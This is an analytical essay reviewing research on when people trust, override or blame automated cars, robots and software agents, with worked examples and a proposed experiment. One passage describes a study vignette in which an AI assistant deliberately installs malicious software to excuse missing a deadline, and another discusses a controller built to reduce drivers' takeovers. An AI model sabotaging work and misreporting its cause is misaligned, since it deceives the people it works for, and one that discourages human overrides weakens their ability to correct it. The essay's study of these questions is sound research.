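Usually the car makes no spoken suggestion, and the driver has to rely on how it has behaved so far. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) studied how quickly people revise their trust. They showed 42 students videos of a simulated Level 3 car approaching hazards such as a broken-down truck. Some students first watched ten videos in which the car handled the hazards, and the others watched ten in which it failed. Each then watched 20 more, in which the car failed once, four times or six times, depending on the session. Every video paused before the car responded, and the students answered, "Would you like to take over control?"

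The students' stated trust soon matched the car's performance, whichever videos they had seen first. Their answers about taking over adjusted less completely. Students who had begun with ten successes more often gave the answer that suited what the car then did. Those who had begun with ten failures were less likely to change their answer after watching the car respond. A run of bad experiences may therefore keep people taking over even after they report trusting the car again.

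The score for suitable answers is a poor measure of judgment, though. A student who never wanted to take over would have scored 95% in the session with one failure and 70% in the session with six, without noticing any of the hazards. The students who had begun with successes may have just been more passive.

Failing to take over is dangerous when the car can't handle a situation. Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019), in *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, had 13 people drive a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Drivers reported their trust continuously with two paddles on the steering wheel, pressing both for complete distrust, one for moderate trust and neither for complete trust. In the first two drives, of about 20 minutes each, the system handled everything. Near the end of the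 third, a trailer in front swerved round a stopped vehicle, a kind of obstacle the system responds to badly.

Liu and colleagues had usable data from ten drivers. Five of them crashed, one without braking first. Among the nine who braked, those who had reported more trust braked later, with a correlation of 0.75. Drivers who trusted the system completely were also more likely to have their right foot well away from the pedals.

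This supports the worry that reassurance delays necessary overrides as well as unnecessary ones, but the way drivers reported trust weakens the evidence. An untouched paddle counted as complete trust, so a driver who forgot the paddles because he was daydreaming would have been recorded as trusting, and the daydreaming would also have made him brake late.

### A controller that tries to prevent distrust

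Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, cite earlier studies that link drivers' falling trust in an automated car to a driving style unlike their own. They built a controller meant to prevent drivers from taking over unprompted for this reason.

It relies on a model in which distrust accumulates until the driver acts. If E(t) is the driver's accumulated evidence against the car at time t, then

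E(t) = E(t − 1) + d × U(t) + random noise.

U(t) measures how differently the car drives from the way this person would. It combines differences in speed and in distance to the vehicle ahead with how late the trip is running. The rate d sets how quickly a given difference turns into distrust, and the driver takes over when E reaches her personal threshold.

In an invented example, d is 1, the car's driving differs from hers by a steady 0.1, and the model updates ten times a second. E then rises by 1 each second, so a driver with a threshold of 40 takes over after 40 seconds. If the difference is half as large, she takes over after 80 seconds, by which time the situation that bothered her may be over. A late brake at one crossing would add little to E, but a car that drives a little too close for a whole minute could bring E up to her threshold.

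*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* notes that reviewers consider accumulation models the most promising explanation of how people respond in takeovers. These models also fit the finding above that people intervene after progress has stalled over several steps.

Zhong and colleagues fitted the model to data from a simulator experiment with 48 people. Each participant followed a vehicle that slowed and sped up again, first driving manually, then with an aggressive automated style and a conservative one. They could see the road, their speed and the time left to reach a meeting, and could take control at any time with a button on the steering wheel. The researchers counted 34 takeovers in 48 automated runs (71%), 19 under the conservative style and 15 under the aggressive one. Many came 30 to 50 seconds into the drive, as the vehicles were speeding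 up again after the slowdown.

None of these takeovers involved suspected wrongdoing. Participants received a cash bonus for arriving within three minutes, so some may have taken over because they were late. The model's lateness term allows for this, but "distrust" is still too strong a word for what the model measures.

Several drivers braked sharply after taking over. To estimate the effect on traffic, Zhong and colleagues simulated five cars following behind, running the simulation 3,000 times with the takeovers and 3,000 times without. In the simulations, the takeovers created disturbances that grew as they passed from car to car.

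The controller learned by trial and error in simulation. It received penalties for driving unlike the human, amplifying speed changes in the traffic, leaving no gap to the vehicle ahead and exceeding 60 miles per hour. The first two penalties can conflict because human drivers also amplify speed changes. In 2,000 further simulations, takeovers were over 12% less frequent than with the controller from the simulator experiment, and over 30% less frequent than with one fitted to data from real automated cars.

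The simulated drivers in this test followed the same accumulation model that Zhong and colleagues had used to train the controller, although with some parameter values held back from training. The result shows that the controller would reduce takeovers if the model were right about people. One reason to doubt the model is that U can never be negative, so apart from noise, distrust can grow or stay level but never shrink, however well the car drives. But the students in the study by Ayoub and colleagues reported regaining trust fairly quickly.

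Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that reducing interventions restricts the driver's freedom and may affect safety, but say their method targets only unnecessary interventions. However, the model has no term for whether the car is about to do something wrong. A car that has failed to detect a stopped vehicle could go on driving as its owner would on a clear road, and her distrust would not grow. A familiar driving style gives her evidence about comfort but very little about what the car has detected, so the familiarity that prevents unnecessary overrides could also delay a necessary one.

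### What to tell the driver, and when

Designers can also give the driver more information without changing how the car drives. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) asked whether a car should announce what it is doing or why. They had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre simulated course. The students steered, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead" and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard nothing.

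Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, so they become passive even about steering, which was still their job. If so, a message meant to reassure supervisors could also make them passive.

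This was the only significant difference among six measures of safe driving, so it may be due to chance. Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made students feel worst, which they attribute to the extra mental effort. But their account is inconsistent, because they define a higher score as a better mood and then report a higher score for the group they say felt worst. The study did not count takeovers, and its clearest result about attitudes is that students rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable when they heard the reason.

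Later experiments varied when the driver heard the explanation. In Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, 32 people rode in a simulated Level 4 car that did unexpected but reasonable things, such as pulling over for a police vehicle. Each person took four drives:

- In one, the car gave no explanations.
- In another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand.
- In another, it explained within a second afterwards.
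- In the last, it explained seven seconds beforehand and then asked for permission, so the person could veto the action.

People trusted the car most when the explanation came first, with significantly higher ratings than when there was no explanation (p = 0.013) or a late one (p = 0.018). Explanations in general made no significant difference to trust, because the late ones didn't help. This fits the pattern Du and colleagues found in earlier studies, where explanations raised trust if they came before the act but not if they came after a takeover request.

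People reported less trust in the car when it asked for permission than when it explained before acting (p = 0.04). They also thought it less intelligent, although they ranked the two drives about equally when comparing all four. Average mental workload was higher when they had to give permission, but neither workload nor anxiety differed significantly across the four drives.

Each drive also had its own three events. For example, a truck stopped abruptly in the drive with late explanations, and an oversized vehicle blocked the road in the drive with early explanations. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from the events rather than the timing of the explanations.

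Du and colleagues told participants not to take over, and none did, so the experiment shows that early explanations can raise trust but not whether they prevent overrides. Early explanations may also be impractical in the cases that frighten drivers most. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in seven seconds, so it can't give seven seconds' warning about a pedestrian who reaches the kerb 60 metres ahead.

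A message could instead tell the driver that the car may have missed a hazard. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers trusted a car more and knew its limits better when it displayed its uncertainty. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' studies also relied on suggestions less when they heard that the system was less accurate. But a driver can't tell from a general accuracy figure whether to worry about this particular approach.

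In the earlier example, the car acts wrongly in 20 of 1,000 approaches. Suppose the driver hears "Check for pedestrians" in 80% of the wrong approaches and 5% of the permissible ones, and overrides only then. He catches 16 of the 20 failures and makes 49 needless overrides. Total harm is 890 units, compared with 1,180 when he relies on seeing the car brake late. He still misses the four failures that come without a warning. The car would not issue a warning for a pedestrian it has not detected, and a driver who has learned to wait for warnings may stop looking.

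### Explaining the consequences to a firefighting supervisor

Verhagen and colleagues' study of firefighting teams comes closer to measuring overrides in moral decisions. In a simulated burning building, 72 participants each supervised two software agents, one after the other, as the agents searched offices and rescued victims. Four kinds of decision came up, including whether to put out a fire before evacuating someone and whether to send in human firefighters for a critically injured victim.

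An agent either made each decision or passed it to the participant, depending on how morally sensitive it predicted the decision to be. Verhagen and colleagues had built the predictions from ratings by 54 other people. For sending firefighters to a victim, the predicted sensitivity is

M = 6.47 − 0.05R,

where R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. The formula subtracts 1.91 if the temperature is below a safety threshold, and 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Suppose the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source. With 40 minutes left, M is 4.47. The less autonomous agent passed on any decision above 3.5, so it would leave this one to the participant. The more autonomous agent would keep it, because its limit was 5.0. With 20 minutes left, M is 5.47, and both would pass it on.

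Participants saw the features of the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. A third saw only this. Another third also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and the rest saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Everyone could hand a decision over to the agent or override it by taking a decision back, and the software logged each override.

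The less autonomous agent handed about 71% of decisions to participants, while the more autonomous one handed over only about 19%. Just over half of the participants noticed a difference between the agents, but participants changed the more autonomous agent's choice of who should decide significantly more often and rated its moral qualities lower.

Participants who saw an explanation of the consequences took decisions back more often than those who saw the feature contributions or no extra information. With the more autonomous agent, this difference grew once the predicted sensitivity passed 4.1, while the override rate in the other two groups stayed roughly flat. One participant took back a decision because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". The overall association between explanation and behaviour was significant but weak, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1.

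More overrides may have been the right result. Verhagen and colleagues set their standard at a sensitivity of 4.2, where the people they surveyed began to feel uncomfortable about an agent deciding. By that standard, participants intervened too little, taking back only 27% of the decisions at or above 4.2 that the more autonomous agent kept. The consequences seem to have prompted overrides mainly at or above that level. But discomfort is a weak measure of who should decide, since a person can be uncomfortable with an agent that would choose well.

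The extra overrides also did not clearly change what happened to the victims. Participants rescued between 82% and 100% of them, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Most participants rescued every victim, so the task left little room for an override to help or harm.

More information also had a drawback. Verhagen and colleagues scored human control on several measures and took the lowest as the overall score. Participants' sense of being in control of the work, which included time pressure, was the lowest measure in 24% of cases among those who saw the consequences, compared with about 16% in each of the other groups. They attribute this to the greater mental demands of stepping in more often.

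The explanations changed overrides without significantly changing trust, so the higher trust that Du and colleagues measured may not mean that people would take over less. The content of the explanation also matters. "Obstacle ahead" lets the driver know what the car has detected, whereas a list of consequences gives a supervisor new reasons to think that she should make the decision.

### The missing experiment

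None of these experiments counts overrides while varying moral ambiguity and holding physical danger constant. The firefighting study counts overrides, but under its formulas, decisions about sending in firefighters become more sensitive as the building nears collapse, so participants who took back those decisions might have been responding to the danger alone. In the driving studies, people mostly worry about crashes or delays.

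The closest experiment is the earlier test of reassuring robots by Rani and colleagues, in which every robot was harmless. But the robot that people stopped most often also passed closer to the valuable item than the others did, so it may have looked more dangerous as well as more ambiguous.

A better experiment would show everyone the same movement and change only the information that determines whether it is permissible. Suppose participants act as remote operators of driverless taxis. They watch a video of a taxi pulling slowly into an empty parking bay reserved for disabled people, with nobody nearby, and can press a button to stop the taxi. Only the passenger record beside the video varies.

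| What the record shows | Is parking there permissible? | What a stop would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A valid permit | Yes | An unneeded override |
| A permit check still in progress | Yes in 80% of runs | An unneeded override in 80% of runs |
| No permit | No | A needed override |
| No permit, but a broken leg | People disagree | An objection to the taxi's norm |

Operators would need a reason to avoid both kinds of mistake. The experimenters could deduct one point from an operator's pay for a needless stop, which strands a passenger who may have trouble walking, and three points for letting a taxi wrongly take the bay. An operator who cares only about pay should then override only if the chance that the taxi is wrong is above a threshold of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. In the runs where the check is still in progress, that chance is only 20%, so an operator who knows these figures should leave the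 taxi alone. If operators stop it anyway, moral ambiguity is producing more overrides than the stakes justify.

To compare this effect with the effect of danger, half of the videos could include a pedestrian walking close to the taxi. A separate group should see the record with each video and rate how dangerous the scene looks, to check that the permit information doesn't change the apparent danger.

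The experimenters could then show some operators an explanation, such as "nearest free bay to the destination", and others a justification, such as "the passenger is entitled to this bay". Each type of message should sometimes appear when the taxi is wrong, for instance because it has read an out-of-date record. Otherwise the experiment could show whether a message reduces unneeded stops, but not whether it also prevents needed ones.

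The case of the passenger with the broken leg tests disagreement over norms. The experimenters would ask operators a week beforehand whether someone in that position may use the bay. If operators who object stop the taxi more often or sooner when they have clear information, legible behaviour increases overrides where people disagree about the norm.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. If ambiguity doubled the rate of unneeded stops from 10% to 20%, and each operator watched one run, the experimenters would need about 200 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Showing each operator many runs would reduce the number of people needed, but operators who had just watched a taxi make a mistake would probably be quicker to stop the next one.

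## How people judge a machine's conduct and blame those who override it

Without an experiment like that, most of the evidence on how people judge a machine's morals comes from surveys, in which participants read a story or watch a video and then answer questions. They usually know how the story ended, can take their time and lose nothing if they are wrong, whereas the driver at the crossing has about a second and a half to decide whether to grab the wheel. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* (2025), a driving-simulator study, notes that what drivers do in a dilemma can differ from what they would prefer to do, because they may not have taken in everything that is happening or may react by reflex, for example by turning right.

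Surveys can measure what motives people attribute to a machine and whom they blame after an accident, which a count of takeovers cannot. Both could affect how readily people take over, because they shape what people expect beforehand.

### Hidden motives

People who suspect that a machine serves somebody's hidden interest need less evidence to stop it. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested whether people suspect an AI less than a human when either has the job of making sure a company follows moral rules that others have already set, such as a ban on forced labour. In the first three of their five studies, participants read the same description of the job, which a company had given to either a human or an AI. They then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to buy from the company. For a bank, the rating also covered how appropriate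 they found the conduct.

| What the company sells | Participants | Rating with an AI in the job | Rating with a human in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Banking | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 |

All four differences were statistically significant. In the banking study, participants also rated the extent to which the agent had ulterior motives, giving the AI 3.02 and the human 4.36. This gap statistically accounted for part of the AI's advantage.

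But the stories gave the human an obvious reason to cheat. The company paid its executives according to profit, and in the shoe study the human was one of those executives. Nyilasy and colleagues chose such settings to study cases where self-interest conflicts with a rule. The result may therefore be mostly due to the bonuses, and people might trust a human inspector with a fixed salary just as much as an AI.

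In a fourth study, Nyilasy and colleagues told half of the 601 participants that the agent had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. The researchers expected this to remove the AI's advantage, since participants now knew that either agent could be compromised, but the advantage barely changed, at 0.30 points instead of 0.32. The bad record did lower willingness to buy by about 1.35 points for both agents, roughly four times the AI's advantage. People seem to give a machine some initial credit for having no motives of its own, but one known lapse outweighs that credit.

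The fifth study asked 302 people whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a slider from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 when the rules were already fixed and 34.5 when the agent had to work out what the rules should be. So people were more willing to accept an AI that applied rules than one that made them, but on average they didn't prefer it to a human even for applying rules. Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 points in the fixed-rules group.

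An AI that only applies clear rules rarely has to do anything morally ambiguous. An autonomous taxi applies a rule when it keeps to the speed limit, but it makes a moral decision when it decides that a medical emergency justifies speeding. If the fifth study is a good guide, people will trust the taxi least when it makes the moral decision, which is also when it matters most that they don't override it.

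Good motives also don't remove every reason for suspicion. A machine with no motives can still fail to detect a pedestrian, as the driver at the crossing fears. When people do worry about motives, as with the cleaning robot near the safe, they may be thinking of the company behind the machine. In that case, telling them that the robot has no desires wouldn't address their worry.

### Judging all machines by one

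People may also distrust a machine because of what a different one did. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had people read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its work. The assistant was described as an AI to some participants and as a human to others.

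Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and the wider group it belonged to were to do various immoral things. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In the second, with 684 people, it was either AIs in general or humans in general, and the assistant was named Ezal.

| Group that participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Change |
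|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

The difference between chatbots and human assistants in the first experiment could be due to chance. In the second, one AI's sabotage damaged the reputation of AIs in general, while one human's sabotage hardly affected the reputation of humans in general. Even after reading about the sabotage, though, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans in general to behave immorally. Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly as a group, but this is true only of how much participants' opinions changed.

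A larger change isn't necessarily prejudice either, because people know much less about AIs than about humans. If someone thinks 5% of AIs would commit sabotage, and her belief has the weight of ten observations, one bad case raises her estimate to 1.5/11, or 14%. If she holds the same belief about humans with the weight of 1,000 observations, one bad case raises it only to 5.1%. Two robotaxis running the same software are also far more alike than two human drivers, so a fault in one is good evidence about the other. This defence works less well for cars from different companies. It also doesn't quite fit the experiments, because the assistant was fictional and its sabotage was no evidence about anything.

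Even a small spillover of distrust could change whether a driver overrides her car. In the earlier crossing example, she should take over when the chance that the car is doing wrong exceeds 9.1%. If she believes that her car does wrong in 1% of approaches, a suspicious-looking approach raises this chance to 8.3%, so she leaves the car alone. If news about another company's car makes her raise the 1% to 2%, the same approach raises the chance to 15.5%, so she takes over. If her own car's true rate is still 1%, those takeovers do more harm than good. Manoli and colleagues didn't measure interventions, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

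Explaining a machine's reasons may not repair its reputation. Wilson and Theodorou (2019), in *Slam the Brakes*, put people in a virtual-reality car that had to crash into one of two pedestrians, chosen by characteristics such as occupation, body size and gender. One group believed a human was controlling the car. A second knew a machine was in control but learned nothing about how it decided, and a third received a report of which characteristics had influenced the choice.

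Participants considered the self-driving car less morally to blame than the supposed human driver. The report helped them understand the decision and made the car seem less like a person with intentions. But participants were distressed that a system would choose victims by social characteristics at all, and most wanted it to choose at random. People in earlier surveys had seemed more willing to rank victims. Sitting in a simulated car may have changed what participants found acceptable, which is another reason for caution about answers to written stories.

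### Blame for stepping in and for holding back

A person who can override a machine may also consider what others will say about him if somebody gets hurt. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people in the United States to assign blame when a car under shared control kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to monitor the first and correct any errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine. The stories described two kinds of accident:

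- In a missed intervention, the main driver stays in a lane where a pedestrian is walking, and the second driver fails to steer away. Both have made a mistake.
- In a bad intervention, the main driver correctly stays in the lane, and the second driver steers into another lane and kills a pedestrian there. Only the second driver has made a mistake.

The driver who swerved at the crossing would have committed a bad intervention if he had hit someone. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, both from 0 to 100. Awad and colleagues combined the two ratings, because they found no significant difference between them. These are the averages from their first study, of 786 people:

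| Arrangement | Accident | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human monitors | Missed intervention | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Machine drives, human monitors | Bad intervention | 86.9 | 16.2 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | Missed intervention | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | Bad intervention | 19.3 | 83.9 |

When a human and a machine share the driving and both make mistakes, people blame the human more, whichever of the two was supposed to be monitoring. If only one makes a mistake, people blame that driver, and about equally whether it is the human or the machine. A second study, of 779 people, found the same pattern. Participants had rated humans and machines as about equally competent, so a belief that machines can't help their mistakes doesn't explain the extra blame on the human.

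A human supervisor gets 86.9 points of blame for a fatal override of a car that was driving correctly, about 14 more than the 72.7 for a fatal failure to override. Suppose he cares only about avoiding blame, and p is again the probability that the car is about to do wrong. If both mistakes are equally likely to kill, his average blame is 86.9(1 − p) for overriding and 72.7p for holding back. He should therefore override when p is above 86.9/(86.9 + 72.7), or about 0.54. Someone who wanted only to prevent deaths would override when p is above 0.5.

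In the crossing example, a needless swerve is much less dangerous than a missed pedestrian. If it is a tenth as likely to kill, the supervisor's threshold falls to 8.69/(8.69 + 72.7), or 0.107, compared with 0.091 for someone who minimises harm. The fear of blame makes him slightly less willing to act, but a suspicious-looking approach, at 0.155, is above both thresholds, so he would act either way.

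This calculation assumes that everyone later learns what the car would have done, as the readers of the stories did. After a real swerve, the evidence may exist only in the car's logs. Suppose investigators can prove that a needless fatal override was needless in half of cases, and that in the other half the supervisor gets only 19.3 points, the blame that people gave a human who made no mistake. The average blame for a needless fatal override is then 53.1, and the threshold falls to 0.068. The supervisor has a reason to override too readily, because his own mistake is harder to prove than the car's. Better logs would make a blame-averse supervisor slower to override, but logs can also be wrong, as the earlier example of the misclassified pedestrian showed.

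Awad and colleagues suggest that people might learn to drive in ways that shift blame to the machine, for instance by not correcting its mistakes. Their ratings give a supervisor little reason to try this, because one who does nothing while the car kills someone still receives 72.7 points of blame, more than the car. In the second study, a fully autonomous car that failed to steer away received 75.6 points, but a car that did the same under a human supervisor received 59.5. A manufacturer could therefore escape some blame by keeping a person in the car with the power to override it, even if that person almost never prevents a crash. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be lenient towards manufacturers for the same reason, and argue that safety regulation may have to come from legislators.

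It is unclear how far these numbers can be trusted, because the participants were online workers who answered in 2017, when few people had any experience of such cars. Manoli and colleagues cite other studies with conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Every bad intervention in the first two studies was a fatal swerve, so the results don't show how people judge a needless override that hurts nobody, or a driver who brakes too early. A driver with a second and a half to react won't be thinking about blame. Blame is more likely to affect decisions he makes in advance, such as whether to keep his hands on the wheel, or those of a remote operator who has a minute to think.

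### Justifications, questions and refusals

What a machine says about its conduct can change how people judge it. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, summarises an experiment by Malle and Phillips (2023) on robots in moral dilemmas, where both acting and doing nothing may violate a norm. Robots that justified their decision by a moral principle kept people's trust and received less blame. Accurately explaining what had caused the decision didn't have this effect.

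This supports the earlier distinction between explanations and justifications, at least where a norm is at stake. But lower blame isn't always good. A company could give its robots well-worded justifications for conduct that deserved blame, and people who accepted them would be slower to stop the robots next time. A justification is more useful if observers can check it, as when a taxi says that its passenger has a parking permit and the permit is in the window.

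Words cause more trouble when they suggest something the machine doesn't intend. The robot that asks which window to smash does this, because people don't normally ask for details of an order they are going to refuse. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, built a remedy into a working robot control system. When an order is ambiguous, the robot simulates each possible meaning and checks whether carrying it out would involve a forbidden action or outcome, or be beyond its abilities. Its answer depends on how many meanings pass:

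- If none passes, it explains what is wrong with each and does nothing.
- If exactly one passes, it announces that it assumes the person meant this one, and starts on it.
- If several pass, it asks which of those the person meant and leaves out the rest.

In one of Jackson and Williams's examples, a person says "Get the vase" to a robot that must not move a fragile vase, when a plastic vase is also in view. The robot announces that it will fetch the plastic one and that the other is forbidden. If the person meant a third vase that the robot can't see, the robot will fetch the wrong object, but it will at least have checked that fetching that object is permissible. They suggest that robots should wait for confirmation where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

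In a test of the method, 80 people each watched one of two videos in which a man alone in an office asks a robot to steal the cash box for him. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either one, because stealing is forbidden.

Jackson and Williams report their results as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. They found evidence that the refusal made people think the robot itself considered the theft less permissible, with the data about 12,900 times more probable than if the refusal had made no difference. People also thought the refusing robot was more intelligent and its reply more appropriate. The evidence that the refusal affected people's own view of whether the robot could permissibly steal the box was much weaker but still strong, with a Bayes factor of 18.7.

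The second reply omits the misleading question, but it also reminds viewers that stealing is forbidden, so it might have lowered the ratings even if the first had been harmless. A third video in which the man gives no order, or the robot only says that it doesn't understand, would help show how much each reply changed the ratings. Jackson and Williams allow for both possibilities when they conclude that their method either reinforced the norm or at least avoided weakening it.

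A robot with several reasons to refuse a request has to choose which to give. Hanson and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which a woman asks a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping colleague. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Pushing is somewhat challenging for the robot, and throwing is nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations of action and contents, and chose the refusal they liked best from four options for each.

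| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

About 89% of the choices included the moral reason. Neither the severity of the act nor its difficulty changed this. People disagreed on whether to add the practical reason. Some thought it would help users understand what the robot could do, or discourage them from asking again. Others thought it weakened the moral point, and one wrote, "Its ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor".

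A purely practical refusal, like the question about the cash boxes, can suggest that the machine is willing to comply. Suppose a stranger tells a delivery robot to open its cargo box, and it replies that the lid is stuck. A passer-by could reasonably infer that the robot would have handed over the parcel if the lid had worked, and may block its path to protect the owner's property. "I can't open this for anyone but the customer" is just as easy to say and makes that mistake less likely.

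Hanson and colleagues measured which refusal people preferred, not how they behaved after hearing it. Participants also rated even the mildest requests as fairly wrong, at 4.7 out of 7 on average, so the experiment offers little guidance for cases where the person giving the order sincerely believes it is permissible. In those cases, replying "That would be wrong" might start an argument.

### Overtaking a cyclist

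People often disagree about ordinary driving as well as extreme dilemmas. NC State University (2025) studied moral judgement in everyday traffic and reports that better deeds and consequences made conduct more acceptable. Participants who leaned towards judging acts by duties, by results or by the character of the person acting did not detectably differ in how much weight they gave to the agent, the deed and the consequence. If that holds more widely, a designer can't predict who will object to a car's conduct by asking people which moral theory they favour, and would do better to ask about particular manoeuvres.

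In an invented case, a Level 2 car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 18 km/h on a road with a solid centre line that the car may not legally cross. The lane is 3.2 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the first metre from the kerb and the car is 1.9 metres wide. If the car overtakes within its lane, it passes 30 centimetres from her. To leave her 1.5 metres, it has to cross the line by 1.2 metres. The line continues for another 600 metres, and staying behind her for that distance takes about 77 seconds longer than driving it at 50 km/h.

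Almost everybody would reject the 30-centimetre gap, because it endangers the cyclist to save time. They may not agree on what the car should do instead:

- The cyclist wants plenty of room, and might find a car behind her for two minutes more unpleasant than one that passes widely.
- The passenger and the drivers queuing behind want to get past.
- An oncoming driver wants his lane clear, and relies on the line to keep it so.
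- The supervising driver may believe that a solid line is absolute, or that it exists to prevent head-on collisions and matters less on an empty road.

Putting safety first rules out the narrow gap but leaves open whether the car should wait or cross. The car waits if the law comes second, but if the purpose of the law comes second, it may cross when it can see that nobody is coming. Passing at 40 km/h and gaining 25 metres on the cyclist takes about four seconds. In that time, the car and an oncoming car at 50 km/h would together cover about 100 metres, so the passing car needs a clear view well beyond that.

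The car can settle some of the driver's factual doubts by how it drives. If it drops back from the cyclist, indicates, and moves fully into the other lane instead of drifting towards it, he can tell that it has detected her and is changing lanes to give her room. But if he thinks the car mustn't cross the line, this doesn't answer his objection and only gives him more time to raise it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 supervising drivers, 20 object to the car crossing the line and 80 accept it. When the car's intention is unclear, 20% of those who accept crossing step in because they fear the car has not detected the cyclist, and only 40% of the objectors realise in time what it is doing. When the car makes its intention clear, 5% of those who accept crossing step in for that reason, and 90% of the objectors realise in time.

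| Drivers who object to crossing | Overrides when the intention is unclear | Overrides when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| 20 out of 100 | 16 from doubt, 8 from disagreement | 4 from doubt, 18 from disagreement |
| 40 out of 100 | 12 from doubt, 16 from disagreement | 3 from doubt, 36 from disagreement |

With 20 objectors, the total falls from 24 to 22, but with 40 it rises from 28 to 39. The break-even point is about 23 objectors. With 40, an engineer who counted only the total might conclude that the clearer behaviour had failed, although it removed three-quarters of the mistaken overrides.

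Clearer behaviour also changes when people object, which probably matters more than how often they object. A driver who only realises what is happening when the car is beside the cyclist may steer back towards her. One who sees the indicator four seconds beforehand can touch the brake or press a button to keep the car in its lane. If a late override causes 10 units of harm and an early one causes 1, the 28 unclear cases cause 280 units of harm and the 39 clear ones cause 39. Clearer behaviour can't determine which rule is right, but it can let people who disagree with the car override it while that is still safe.

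The designer can also look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules. If the solid line ended after 100 metres, waiting would take only 13 seconds longer, and few people willing to cross the line would take over to save that time. If the line continues for 600 metres, no manoeuvre will please everyone, so somebody has to decide in advance what the car should do. Knowing how people assign blame won't settle that decision. In a third study by Awad and colleagues, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the driver who made the deadlier choice received only about 12 more points of blame than the other, compared with around 60 when the mistake was obvious.

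At Level 2, the supervising driver has a good claim to decide between the two, because he is still legally the driver. If he wants to stay behind the cyclist, a setting that stops the car from crossing solid lines would spare him from overriding it on every such road. His claim doesn't extend to the 30-centimetre gap, since the cyclist would bear the risk. A passenger in a driverless taxi has a weaker claim, because she isn't responsible for how it drives. She can ask to get out and complain to the company or the regulator, but there is little reason to let her change a manoeuvre midway. The cyclist can't choose any setting, so the rules have to account for her interests before the car sets off.

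## Interventions recorded on public roads

Drivers, police officers and firefighters on real roads have more at stake than people answering a survey, but the evidence from their interventions is patchy. It usually covers only what the person did and what the car had done until then, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done next.

### What a disengagement record contains

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its roads to report disengagements every year. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement occurred when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The reports gave the type of road, who or what ended automated driving (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and a plain-language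 description of the cause.

A test driver who grabs the wheel, as the driver did at the crossing, believes that safety requires it, but under this definition the company had to decide whether it really did. Companies seem to have interpreted the rule in different ways. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a messy statistic because different teams reported different things. In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new regulations, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, later described the old rule more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

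Outsiders still use the counts to rank companies. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that the company Nuro recorded 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles, compared with one every 2,044 miles in 2024. The group took this as a bad sign, but the rate could also have risen because Nuro moved to harder streets or told its test drivers to take over sooner.

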